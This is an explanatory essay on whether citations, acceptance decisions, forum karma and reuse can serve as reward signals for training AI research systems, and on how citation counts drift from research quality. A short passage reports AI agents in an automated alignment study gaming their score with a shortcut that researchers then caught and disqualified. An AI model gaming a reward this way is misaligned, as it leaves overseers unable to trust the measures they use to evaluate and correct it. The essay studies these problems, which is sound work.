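# Citations, acceptance and downstream adoption as proxy rewards for research quality

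## What the signals are and why they are considered as rewards

Scientists and their employers often judge research by how other people received it. The most common measure is the citation count, the number of later works that list a paper among their references. Another is acceptance by a selective journal or conference, and people also look at online attention, votes on discussion forums and reuse of a paper's code. These measures already strongly affect careers. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (Thelwall and Yang, 2025) cites a 2024 Springer Nature survey of 3,827 researchers, in which 55% said that evaluators assessed their work entirely or mostly with numerical indicators and only 2% reported purely qualitative assessment.

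More recently, AI researchers have begun to train models on the same records, because a training method called reinforcement learning needs a score for every output. The model produces many outputs, each receives a score (the reward), and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. A training run may require many thousands of these scores. A set of tests can score a computer program, and a proof checker can score a proof in a formal language. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) credits checkable rewards like these with large gains in mathematical reasoning and code generation. It also points out that such rewards need a known right answer, and that nobody has one for whether a research idea is good.

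### Why alignment research has few automatic checks

The lack of a score is especially troublesome in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear success criteria that experts agree on, while fuzzy tasks don't. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks well. Few could define exactly what makes a photograph show a bus, for example, but nearly everyone can tell. Fuzzy tasks become a problem when human judgement is systematically wrong, and Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research contains many tasks like this. For instance, researchers have to decide how far a result from a weak, safe model applies to a powerful one,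 and they have to combine dozens of findings that may all rest on the same mistaken assumption.

Some alignment research can be scored numerically. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model using only the guidance of a much weaker one. Their score was the share of the strong model's possible improvement that this training recovered. Two human researchers reached 23% in seven days, and the AI agents reached 97% after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, extended the approach to ten faults that benchmarks can measure, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's stated belief).

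Anthropic chose its problem because it had a single objective measure of success, which it says most alignment problems lack. Even with this measure, the agents tried to game the score. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, so it skipped the weak teacher and told the strong model always to choose that answer. The researchers were able to catch this and disqualify the entry because they knew what a legitimate solution looked like.

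Such scores leave out much of the field. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists some of the work that remains for human researchers: building threat models (accounts of how an AI system could cause harm), designing new metrics and interpreting surprising results. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, groups choosing metrics with conceptual research, and thinks such research is harder to automate than experiments because it offers no verifiable signal of progress.

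Research on AI capabilities, the work of making models more able, is also full of vague judgements, as Griffin (2026) acknowledges in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*. A capabilities idea is hard to judge in isolation, but a good one eventually raises a benchmark score, and a developer can collect that feedback fairly safely. The corresponding test in alignment would be to deploy a misaligned superintelligence and observe the result. Griffin also doubts that it is wise to optimise for work that merely looks good to human evaluators, which is close to what citations and upvotes measure.

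Success is hard to measure even when an agent only has to repeat an existing study. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) had the original figure from each paper to compare against, but reproducing the figure did not establish that an agent had designed a sound experiment or stayed faithful to the paper's claim, so a judge with a rubric supplied the reward. In *Scientist World* (2026), each task came with a metric to improve. The reward set could therefore consist of 1,500 ideas with measured results, and the developers deliberately excluded scores from language-model judges. When results can be measured this way, there is little reason to use citations as a reward.

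Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, is fairly hopeful about relying on human judgement for experimental work, because he thinks it resembles normal science, which humanity has a good record of evaluating. He is more worried about conceptual work, where the main check is people thinking about it. Bowkis and colleagues agree that science has generally progressed, but they credit repeated testing, which corrected bad judgements over time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's measurements of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. A research system trained on the reception of physics papers in 1880 would presumably have learned to study the aether, because community reception can reflect a correction only after somebody has made it.

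### Five signals of reception

A citation is a reference in one work to another. Researchers produce citations as a by-product of writing papers, and databases collect them at little cost per paper. Citing habits differ between fields, so analysts often use field-normalised citations, which divide a paper's count by the average for its field and year. The main practical drawback is the wait, which Thelwall and Yang put at several years for an adequate citation window (the period after publication in which citations are counted). In *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research*, Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues (2025) allowed papers at least a year before comparing their citations with their review scores, because early counts vary so much.

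Venue acceptance is the decision of a journal or conference to publish a paper, usually after other researchers have reviewed it. It arrives sooner than citations but takes far more labour to produce. NeurIPS (2025), a leading machine-learning conference, used 21,921 technical reviewers and 1,985 area chairs, who oversee the reviews, to evaluate 21,575 submissions. It accepted 5,290 of them as posters, about one in four. For the following year's meeting, NeurIPS set a deadline of 6 May 2026 for full papers and scheduled its decisions for 24 September, twenty weeks later. Training on past decisions requires no new reviewing, but a developer who submits new papers adds to the reviewers' workload.

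Social media attention includes posts, shares and likes about a paper. Analysts usually group it with news stories and saves in reference-management software as altmetrics. Anyone with an account can contribute, including the authors and their press offices. The first counts can arrive within hours, and sharing a paper takes almost no effort.

Forum karma is the vote total of a post on a discussion forum. It matters here because alignment researchers publish many of their arguments on LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum. LessWrong gives more weight to strong votes from members with more karma. According to the site's guide, by jimrandomh and others, an ordinary vote is worth one or two points, while a strong vote is worth one point from a newcomer, six from a member with 1,000 karma and sixteen from a member with 500,000. The total also depends on which community votes. *Alignment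 remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), a public essay adapted from an internal Anthropic document, had 416 points on LessWrong and 137 on the Alignment Forum about a year after publication.

Downstream adoption means that later researchers or companies use a paper's code, data, model or method in their own work. It leaves traces such as downloads, copies of a code repository and imports into other software. Adopting a paper's work takes more effort than voting on the paper, since somebody has to get the code or method to work. The delay ranges from days for a convenient tool to years for a method that has to become standard practice. A threat model or a philosophical argument may have no code to reuse, so download and import counts give poor coverage of the work that most lacks an automatic check.

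| Signal | Who produces it | Main cost | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Authors of later papers | Little beyond collecting the data | Several years for a stable count |
| Venue acceptance | Reviewers, chairs and editors | Many hours of expert labour | Months |
| Social media attention | Readers, journalists, authors | Very little | Hours to weeks |
| Forum karma | Forum members | A little reading time | Hours to weeks |
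| Code and method reuse | Later researchers and developers | Effort to install or adapt the work | Days to years |

### Quality and impact

A paper's impact is its observed effect on later work, whether or not the paper is correct, so a widely used paper is not necessarily a good one. Thelwall and Yang note that groups of academics usually define research quality in terms of rigour, originality and significance, without mentioning citations.

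Rigour is the care taken to make findings reliable. Originality is novelty in the goal, methods or findings. Significance is the actual or likely value of the work to scholars or society. A paper can do well on one and poorly on another. For example, a careful repetition of a famous experiment may be highly rigorous but hardly original.

Citations are most defensible as a measure of significance, and then only of scholarly significance. Thelwall and Yang give several reasons for caution. Authors cite work to criticise it or to fill in trivial background, and they leave out important sources that seem too obvious to mention. A study that disproves earlier results may close down a line of enquiry, which is valuable but leaves few people with reason to cite it. A finding that improves medical practice may also do most of its good outside the literature.

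Tong and colleagues offer an unusually exact definition of impact, which makes the distinction easy to see. Let c₁(p) be the number of new citations that paper p receives in the first year after publication, c₂(p) the number in the second year, and so on. With E standing for the expected value, the impact of the paper is

I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

with no end date. Nothing in the sum depends directly on whether the paper's findings are true. Truth can enter only through the behaviour of later authors, if they notice errors and cite accordingly. For alignment research this is an awkward property, because the outcome that Bowkis and colleagues fear is a body of work that looks convincing and is wrong.

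### Turning a signal into a reward

A proxy reward is a measurable quantity that developers train a system on, in place of what they want. Any of the five signals would be a proxy reward for good research. Developers can use a proxy reward in two ways.

Each published paper already has a citation count, and many have an acceptance decision, so a developer can train a model to predict either one from the text of the paper. The predictions of this reward model then serve as the reward when another model learns to write papers or propose ideas. Tong and colleagues do this with citations and call it reinforcement learning from community feedback. *ReviewGuard* (2026), a system for assisting peer review, also builds its training reward from citations, and acknowledges that the counts are a noisy proxy for scientific value.

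The alternative is to release the AI-written paper and use its actual acceptance or rejection, votes and citations as the reward. These signals are responses to the paper itself, whereas a reward model can only extrapolate from papers that other people wrote. But it is hard to see how this could work at scale. A model might be obsolete before its first citations arrived, and each paper would take up people's time. A training run that submitted another twenty thousand papers to NeurIPS would roughly double the 2025 reviewing load and yield only one accept-or-reject signal per paper.

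Labels on past papers already exist in large numbers, so training does not have to wait for them. Tong and colleagues started from 2.1 million arXiv papers, paired papers from the same field and year, and marked the one with significantly more citations in each pair as preferred. They obtained 720,341 pairs without paying annotators to compare the papers. Each citation count also pools the choices of many researchers, which reduces the effect of one person's odd preferences but not of a prejudice the whole field shares.

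Expert ratings of individual papers are much scarcer. In the 2021 round of the UK's Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment of university research, panels of senior academics spent a year grading outputs. Thelwall and Yang explain that the organisers then destroyed the individual scores as a matter of policy and published only the distribution of grades for each submission, roughly a university department. Anyone hoping to train on those judgements can therefore use only departmental averages.

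So the attraction is real, and whether it survives scrutiny depends on four questions:

- Does the signal track quality? A useful reward should favour rigorous, original and significant work over work that lacks these properties.
- What else does it track? An author's fame or a fashionable topic could raise a score without improving the research, and a model could learn to exploit the difference.
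- When does it arrive? A slow signal leaves recent work unlabelled, and a fast one may record a reaction that people later revise.
- Does it hold under optimisation? A measure can lose its link with quality once people or systems aim at it, a tendency known as Goodhart's law.

Hoepner and colleagues want an automatic metric to be efficient to compute, indicate scientific quality reliably and generalise to unseen future work. Those are sensible requirements for grading existing papers, but training is more demanding because the system keeps changing its output in whatever direction raises the score. Bowkis and colleagues expect that after training on human approval, the remaining errors will mostly be those that reviewers are least likely to catch. A reward model that predicts citations well on ordinary papers could therefore still be a poor guide to papers written by a system trained to score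 well on it.

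## Models of how recognition accumulates and drifts from quality

Citation counts can drift away from quality without anybody cheating. A heavily cited paper appears in more reference lists, so more people find it, and some of them cite it too. A few simple mathematical models show how far this feedback can push counts away from quality. They leave out nearly everything about real research, but that makes it easier to see which assumption produces the drift.

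### Cumulative advantage

The sociologist Robert Merton described the general pattern in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), named after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have much receive more. Price's *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976) turned it into a model of counts. In its simplest form, a paper's chance of receiving the next citation is proportional to the citations it already has. A paper with no citations would then never receive one, so Price counts publication as the first citation.

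Suppose two papers of identical quality start with one citation each, and each paper's chance of getting the next citation is proportional to the number it already has. The first new citation is equally likely to go to either paper. Whichever paper gets it has a 2/3 chance of getting the next one, and if it gets that too, a 3/4 chance of the one after. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn, because it works like drawing a ball at random from an urn and putting it back with another of the same colour.

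After n new citations, any particular sequence in which paper A received k of them has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences, so the probability that paper A received exactly k new citations is the product, 1/(n + 1), whatever k is. Paper A is therefore as likely to have received none of the new citations as half or all of them.

As citations accumulate, A's share settles at a fixed value that is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025), an undergraduate text, gives a proof. One time in five, A's share ends up below 0.1 or above 0.9, which is a split of 90 to 10 or wider. If authors ignored the existing counts and tossed a fair coin each time, the split would approach 50 to 50.

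According to the same text, the first handful of draws largely fixes the outcome. If one of the papers leads by seven citations to three, for example, it has a 91% chance of staying ahead in the long run, even though the lead arose by luck. A longer citation window therefore doesn't help much here, because the shares become more stable around values that were set by early luck.

Stronger-than-proportional feedback produces even more unequal outcomes. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) describes urns in which the chance of drawing a colour depends on the square of the number of balls of that colour, or on another function that grows faster than the number itself. If citations worked this way, one of our two identical papers would eventually receive every new citation.

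Price preferred an urn model without direct competition, since going uncited today should not lower a paper's chances of being cited tomorrow. In his version, a paper with n successes so far has a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of another, and its run ends at the first failure. Out of 1,000 identical papers, about 500 would be expected to have no successes, about 100 to have nine or more, and about ten to have 99 or more. Price's general theory produces a similarly top-heavy distribution, which he argued fits citation data. Very unequal citation counts are therefore poor evidence of equally large differences in quality. They don't prove that the papers are equal either, since real differences could produce a similar distribution.

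### What "fitness" measures

Papers do differ, of course, and Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, allowed for this. In their model, a paper's chance of attracting a citation at a given time is proportional to three things multiplied together: its citations so far, an ageing factor that eventually declines as its ideas lose their novelty, and a constant that they call fitness. Solving the model gives the total number of citations t days after publication:

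c(t) = m [exp(λ Φ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1]

Here m is the average length of a reference list, which Wang and colleagues set at 30, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The other parameters are specific to each paper. Relative fitness, λ, is the paper's fitness scaled by constants for the literature as a whole. Immediacy, μ, determines when citations peak, with a larger value meaning a later peak. Longevity, σ, determines how slowly interest fades.

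For one physics paper, the best fit was λ = 2.87, μ = 7.38 and σ = 1.2. The model puts the bulk of a paper's citations around e^μ days after publication, which for this paper is about 1,600 days, or 4.4 years. At that point the formula gives 96 citations. In the long run Φ approaches 1, and the total approaches

c(∞) = m (e^λ − 1)

or about 500. Immediacy and longevity have dropped out. Because λ sits in an exponent, modest differences in fitness become large differences in citations: a fitness of 1 leads to about 52 citations, 2 to 192 and 3 to 573.

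The model describes citation histories well. Using 463,348 papers from the *Physical Review* journals, Wang and colleagues fitted the model to the first five years of citations for papers from the 1960s, and 93.5% of those papers stayed within the predicted range 25 years later. They also compared papers of similar fitness from three journals of very different prestige. The papers in *Cell* gained citations faster at first, but by year 20 the totals had largely converged. The citation counts of papers that were equal at year two later diverged.

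It would be easy to read this as the discovery of a hidden quality that wins out in the end. But rearranging the last formula gives

λ = ln(1 + c(∞)/m)

so relative fitness is the eventual citation count on a logarithmic scale. Researchers estimate it by fitting the curve to citations, so a false paper and a true one with the same citation history receive the same fitness. Wang and colleagues are open about this: they bypass a paper's intrinsic value and treat fitness as "a collective measure capturing the community's response to a work". An author's fame or a well-chosen topic could raise that response, and the exponent would magnify it just as it magnifies merit.

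The model is still useful because it can correct for timing. Between 1996 and 2005, the estimated lifetime citations of a *Cell* paper rose from 366 to 573, while the typical time to collect them rose from 2.4 to 4 years. The journal's impact factor, which is based on citations soon after publication, fell over roughly the same period. A reward based on early counts would have penalized the journal while its long-run impact was rising.

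Even the timing of citations is hard to predict for the most important papers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't account for late revivals, such as the burst of citations to old superconductivity papers after the discovery of high-temperature superconductors in the 1980s. *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited* (Reia and Fontanari, 2021) examined 4,669 physics papers from 1960 to 1968 and argues that leading models, given about ten years of citations, are very likely to fail to predict the 50-year counts of highly cited papers. Those papers showed no distinctive early pattern. This is compatible with the 93.5% figure because most papers attract few citations, so a forecast can be right about nearly all papers and still miss the highly cited ones.

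### Informational cascades

The urn model assumes that people follow the crowd. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992) that following the crowd can be sensible for people who only want to be right. In an informational cascade, each person does best to copy earlier choices regardless of their own information.

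In one model, a new method is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and researchers decide in turn whether to adopt it. Each sees the earlier choices but not the reasons for them, and forms a private judgement that is correct 70% of the time.

Asha goes first and follows her own judgement, which is favourable. Ben knows this. If he also likes the method he adopts it, and if he doesn't, the two judgements cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose that he adopts. Carla comes next, and her own reading of the method is unfavourable. She can work out how likely this combination of events is in each case:

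- If the method is sound: 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) × 0.3 = 0.1785
- If the method is unsound: 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) × 0.7 = 0.1365

The probability that the method is sound is 0.1785/(0.1785 + 0.1365), or 57%, so Carla should adopt it, against her own judgement. She would also have adopted it if she had liked it, so her choice gives the next researcher no new information. That researcher and everyone after face the same calculation.

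The general formula from Bikhchandani and colleagues gives about a 25% chance of a wrong cascade in this example. A researcher who ignored everybody else would be wrong 30% of the time, so a community of thousands does barely better than one person. A majority vote among 101 independent judgements would almost never be wrong. A thousand adoptions in a cascade may reflect the judgement of only two people, so a citation count may combine far fewer judgements than it seems to.

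Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of a referee who learns that another journal has already rejected a paper, and who should reasonably lean towards rejection. They also expect a theory's adoption to depend on the reputation of its early supporters, because few physicists can examine the evidence for every major theory. But researchers publish their reasons, and when people can see each other's evidence as well as their choices, a long enough run of contrary evidence eventually changes what they do. A later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, covers outcomes ranging from efficient pooling of information to a complete halt in learning. I read the model as putting a well-argued literature nearer the efficient end than a bare list of citations, which mostly records choices.

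A lead in the urn becomes harder to overturn as it grows, but a cascade rests on so little information that a small amount of public evidence can break it. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that 1,000 people whose judgements are right 75% of the time have an 81% chance of ending in the correct cascade with no public evidence, 86% with an average of one public signal and 98% with an average of ten. A published replication could provide such evidence. The earlier citations stay in the total, however, so a cumulative count may keep favouring a method that researchers have already dropped.

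### Selection at a threshold

Acceptance decisions distort the record in another way, because studies of published papers leave out the rejected ones. In the 1940s the physician and statistician Joseph Berkson noticed this problem in hospital data. *Why entanglement?* (2022) gives a simplified version, in which every patient on a ward has symptoms caused by one of two rare viruses. Patients without virus A nearly always have virus B, but only because people with neither virus aren't on the ward.

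McElreath applies the idea to research in *The Haunted DAG & The Causal Terror*, a chapter of the textbook *Statistical Rethinking*. Many people believe that the most newsworthy studies are the least trustworthy. McElreath points out that this pattern will appear if reviewers merely care about both qualities. Take 400 submissions in which striking results and rigorous methods are unrelated, and a conference that accepts any paper with at least one of them:

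| | Rigorous | Not rigorous |
|---|---|---|
| Striking | 100 accepted | 100 accepted |
| Not striking | 100 accepted | 100 rejected |

Among the submissions, half of the striking papers and half of the dull ones are rigorous. Among the accepted papers, half of the striking ones are rigorous, but all of the dull ones are. Selection alone has changed the correlation between strikingness and rigour from zero to −0.5. A reward model trained only on accepted papers might therefore learn that dullness is a sign of rigour, which is true of those papers but wouldn't help it judge an AI system's unfiltered drafts.

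The same conference illustrates range restriction, the weakening of a correlation when only part of the range is observed. Suppose each submission scores one point for being striking and one for being rigorous. The correlation between this score and rigour is 0.71 across all 400 papers, but only 0.5 across the 300 accepted papers, because the papers that scored zero were rejected. If the conference accepted only the 100 papers with both merits, every accepted paper would have the same score and the correlation would be undefined, even though the score had identified the best papers perfectly.

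A weak link between review scores and later success among accepted papers is therefore not good evidence that reviewers can't recognise quality. Selection can completely hide a real relationship, as *W as the Edge of a Wedge* (2024) notes, citing a case from 1911.

### From correlation to training labels

Studies of citations and quality usually report a correlation, r, but a reward model often learns from pairs of papers in which the more cited one carries the label "better". If citations and quality are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and they are linearly related), the probability that the label is right for two random papers is

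P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

This follows from the two papers' differences in citations and in quality, which are also jointly normal with correlation r. The label is right when the two differences have the same sign. After rescaling, the pair of differences is equally likely to point in any direction on a plane. The directions where the differences have opposite signs fill two wedges, each with an angle of arccos(r), and P is the remaining share of the circle.

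*Common language effect size for correlations* (Liu, Carlson and Kelley, 2019) illustrates the measure, which Dunlap proposed in 1994, with the heights of fathers and sons. The correlation is 0.4, so if one man is taller than another, there is a 63% chance that his son is taller than the other man's son. For papers, the label is right 56% of the time at a correlation of 0.2 and 67% of the time at 0.5. Citation counts are far from normal, but the measure depends only on which paper ranks higher, so the formula still applies if the logarithms of the counts are roughly normal and the correlation is measured on that scale.

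These figures are low for training labels. If the correlation were 0.2 and Tong and colleagues had paired papers at random, about 314,000 of their 720,341 labels would have favoured the worse paper.

They didn't pair at random, though. Tong and colleagues kept a training pair only if the counts differed by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of the higher count. For the main test set they required 32 citations and 50%. A wide gap helps because a small lead in citations is easily due to other influences, while a large one implies a larger expected difference in quality. If the gap is d standard deviations, the expected difference in quality is rd, and the spread around it stays the same however wide the gap. The label is then right with probability Φ(rd/√(2(1 − r²))):

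| Correlation | Random pair | Gap of 1 | Gap of 2 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 56% | 61% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 59% | 67% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 66% | 79% | 89% |

The top row shows that a gap can only amplify a relationship that already exists. Cumulative advantage produces wide gaps by itself. In Pólya's urn, two identical papers with a combined count of 100 would pass the training filter 83% of the time and the stricter test filter 67% of the time, but the label would carry no information about quality.

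This kind of luck may do less damage in training than one would expect from the figures. A model that reads only titles and abstracts can't predict which of two identical papers will get lucky, so luck mostly adds noise to the labels, and more data can average it out. Shared preferences are more dangerous. If the first people to cite a paper favour a fashionable topic, and later citations amplify their choice, the labels will be wrong in a way the model can predict from the text. Training on more pairs would then teach the model that preference more reliably, and a wider citation gap between the papers in each pair could strengthen it.

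## Citations compared with replication results

How well a citation gap between two papers predicts a difference in their quality depends on the correlation between citations and quality. Estimating that correlation requires a measure of quality that doesn't come from readers' reactions. For empirical work, the closest measure is replication, in which researchers test the original finding on new data. The new data don't depend on the authors' fame or how many people admired the paper.

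Replication is still an imperfect test. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a failed replication doesn't prove the original claim wrong, since the second study may miss a real effect by chance or differ from the first in some way that nobody noticed. A successful replication doesn't prove the claim right either. If most people misunderstand a survey question, they will probably misunderstand it again in the second study, and the mistaken finding will replicate.

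Replication also doesn't measure importance or originality, since a finding can replicate every time and be neither new nor interesting. In *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, Lewandowsky and Oberauer (2020) deliberately separate replicability from scientific interest. They use citations to measure interest and hold that citations don't predict replicability. They then simulate a research community that replicates only roughly the most cited tenth of findings. Using citation counts to decide which findings are worth checking seems sensible.

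Even very prominent research often goes unreplicated. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* identified 89 highly cited clinical studies, and only 24 of them had an eligible replication. Much of alignment research can't be checked by replication, because a threat model or a conceptual argument has no data to collect again.

### The 153-citation gap

The best-known comparison suggests that papers that fail to replicate are cited more than those that replicate. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) examined 80 papers from three large replication projects: 41 from psychology journals, 18 from economics journals and 21 from *Nature* and *Science*. Half had failed to replicate, meaning the repeat study found no statistically significant effect in the original direction. By the end of 2019, the papers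 that failed had received an average of 153 more citations each than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy write that papers that replicate "are cited 153 times less", meaning a difference of 153 citations, not a ratio. Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, reanalysed a larger version of the data, in which the average paper had 438 citations. If that average holds for Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's 80 papers, those that failed to replicate have roughly 515 citations and those that replicated have roughly 360, a ratio of about 1.4.

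Experts seem to have had some idea which papers were weak, but citation counts did not reflect their doubts. Before the replication results were known, researchers bet on them in prediction markets, where a lower price meant that traders thought a successful replication was less likely. Papers with lower prices had more citations.

There is little evidence that giving more weight to citations from influential papers would make citations a better signal of replicability. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy examined 20,252 citing papers. Those that cited a finding that failed to replicate had 25.6 citations of their own on average, against 23.7 for those that cited a finding that replicated, a difference well within chance. Papers that cited replicated findings were 6 percentage points more likely to appear in an indexed journal, which is a weak signal.

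Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers and editors accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting. They say that they cannot test this and that their results are not evidence about causes. They had no rejected submissions to compare, so selection at the acceptance threshold could explain the pattern instead. Surprising results may also be wrong more often and attract more attention, in which case the same pattern would appear even if reviewers held every paper to the same standard of evidence.

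### How solid the gap is

The sample is small, at 80 papers, and a few of them strongly influence the result. The eight *Nature* and *Science* papers that failed to replicate drew 798 citations in 2019 alone, about 100 each. A set of 19 psychology papers that failed to replicate drew 865 over four years, about 11 each per year, though that set left out most of the highly cited ones. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy estimated the largest gap for the *Nature* and *Science* papers, but the differences between the three projects were not statistically significant.

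Serra-Garcia and Gneezy acknowledge that within psychology alone the citation gap is small and not significant. Of the 100 studies that the 2015 psychology project repeated, their sample of 80 includes only the 41 that had prediction markets. They report that adding the others leaves their pooled result much the same.

*Revised* (2019), an analysis on Ruben Arslan's website, had already found virtually no difference in the psychology project, where papers that replicated had 0.4% more citations than papers that didn't. The standard error was large, so the data are compatible with anything from about a third fewer citations to half as many again. If the failed papers had 1.4 times as many citations, the successful ones would have about 29% fewer, which is just inside that range. The psychology data therefore don't support a gap of that size, but they don't rule it out.

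Raff tried to repeat Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's analysis but could not work out how they had arrived at 80 papers, because the data they provided contained 139 entries. Raff also objected to their use of Poisson regression, which assumes that the variance of counts equals their mean. In these data the mean was 438 and the variance was 504,639. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's main estimate used robust standard errors, which are designed to cope with a wrong assumption about variance.

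More troublingly, the result depended on the source of the citation counts. Raff ran six simple regressions, and papers that failed to replicate did not have significantly more citations in any of them. Google Scholar's counts showed no relationship between citations and replication, while in Semantic Scholar's counts, the papers that replicated had more citations. Raff thinks this instability comes from pooling fields with very different citation rates.

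Raff's preferred model estimates a separate relationship for each field and follows citations year by year. It shows no link between replication and citations in psychology, economics or social science, and a positive link in medicine. In a separate set of machine-learning papers, those with reproducible results had more citations. Raff had chosen many of these papers out of personal interest, so they may not be typical. But machine learning is much closer to most alignment research than social psychology is, so applying the psychology results to alignment research without noting this difference would be a mistake.

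Sorting replications into successes and failures is also a problem. A replication with p = 0.049 counts as a success and one with p = 0.051 as a failure, although the two results are practically the same. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria to their own replications and obtained success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%.

True findings can also fail to replicate. Researchers often choose a replication's sample size by assuming that the original estimate was right. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) shows that the average replication then has less statistical power than its designers intended, even if the original estimates are unbiased. Suppose one study's estimate is 50% too high, another's is 50% too low, and the replicators aim for a 90% chance of success each time. The actual chances are about 58% and nearly 100%, which average about 79%.

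However, mislabelled papers would normally shrink a difference rather than create one, so the 0.05 cutoff can't easily explain the gap. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy still found the gap with a stricter cutoff of 0.005. The result was weaker when they measured replication by the size of the replicated effect instead of pass or fail. A replication that recovered the whole original effect was associated with 85 fewer citations than one that recovered none of it, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057).

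### Larger samples

Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, used 45,144 articles from the behavioural and brain sciences. Nobody tried to replicate most of those articles. For the large sample, they measured two other aspects of rigour, namely whether the reported statistics were consistent and how strongly the data supported the claims.

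A computer program recalculated the p-values in each article and found that 12.6% of the articles had at least one error that changed whether a result was significant. Those articles averaged 52.1 citations, against 46.8 for articles with no such error. But articles with more statistical tests have more chances to contain an error. After Dougherty and Horne controlled for the number of tests, the field and the year of publication, citations no longer predicted errors. Citations also barely predicted the strength of the evidence.

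Only 190 replication attempts, of which 80 succeeded, bear directly on replicability. Taken at face value, the estimate from these attempts implies that ten times as many citations would multiply the odds of a successful replication by 1.7, raising a paper's chances from the average of 42% to about 56%. But the multiplier could plausibly be anywhere from just below 1 to about 3. Dougherty and Horne also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, and it favoured no effect by 13 to 1. Findings from higher-impact journals, however, replicated less often, though that evidence was inconclusive.

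Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023), in *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, covered far more papers by predicting replication results instead of relying on actual replications. They trained a model on the text of papers with known replication results and used it to score more than 14,000 others. A paper's citations were unrelated to its score, although authors with more publications and citations over their careers tended to have higher-scoring papers. Papers that received more media attention had a higher estimated likelihood of failing to replicate. This last result may be specific to psychology. *Visualization toolkits for enriching meta-analyses* reports that, in a set of cancer biology studies, those that fully replicated had higher online attention scores than the rest.

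The reliability of the 14,000 scores depends on that of the model, which was trained on 388 entries. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, found 37 duplicates among these entries and three papers with conflicting labels. When they rebuilt the model directly, it classified 63% of papers correctly, compared with the 68% that Wu and colleagues reported. A version with cleaner data reached 70%.

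The model's scores rose with the number of nouns in a paper and varied with other features of its language, so they may partly reflect prose style. If so, the lack of a relationship between the scores and citations is weak evidence about replicability, however many papers were scored.

### Citations after a failed replication

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found little sign that researchers stop citing papers that fail to replicate. The citation gap persisted after the replication projects published their results, and only 12% of later citations to the failed papers acknowledged the failure or other contrary evidence. Citations could eventually become a useful signal if researchers did stop citing these papers.

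*Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (von Hippel, 2022) followed 98 psychology articles from 2008 whose replications were published by a single project in 2015. A failed replication reduced citations by only 5% to 9% relative to a successful one, and the reduction was not statistically significant. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited the original studies also cited the replication, though an author can acknowledge contrary evidence without citing that project. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* (Schafmeister, 2021) analysed 95 replications from the same project and also found little evidence that citations adjusted to the results.

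Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, found a clearer decline in a larger set of failed replications. They compared the citation trends of 228 psychology papers before and after the papers failed to replicate. According to their model, the failure reduced a paper's citations by 14% on average, from 24.09 to 20.82 a year, and the shortfall grew with time.

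These results conflict less than they seem. A statistically uncertain fall of 5% to 9% could easily be compatible with a true fall of 14%. The 2015 project also emphasised its overall result, as *Revised* notes, so many researchers may not have noticed the individual failures.

Von Hippel had successful replications for comparison, while Clark and colleagues used the papers that failed to replicate as their own controls. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that growing criticism of older research methods, or something else, might have lowered the citations anyway. The direction of the effect is fairly believable, but its size is much less certain.

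Even very public replication failures seem to have had modest effects on citations. *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* (Hardwicke and colleagues, 2021) examined how earlier psychology findings were cited after four prominent multi-laboratory projects strongly contradicted them. Clark and colleagues summarise the outcome as small declines in favourable citations and small increases in unfavourable ones.

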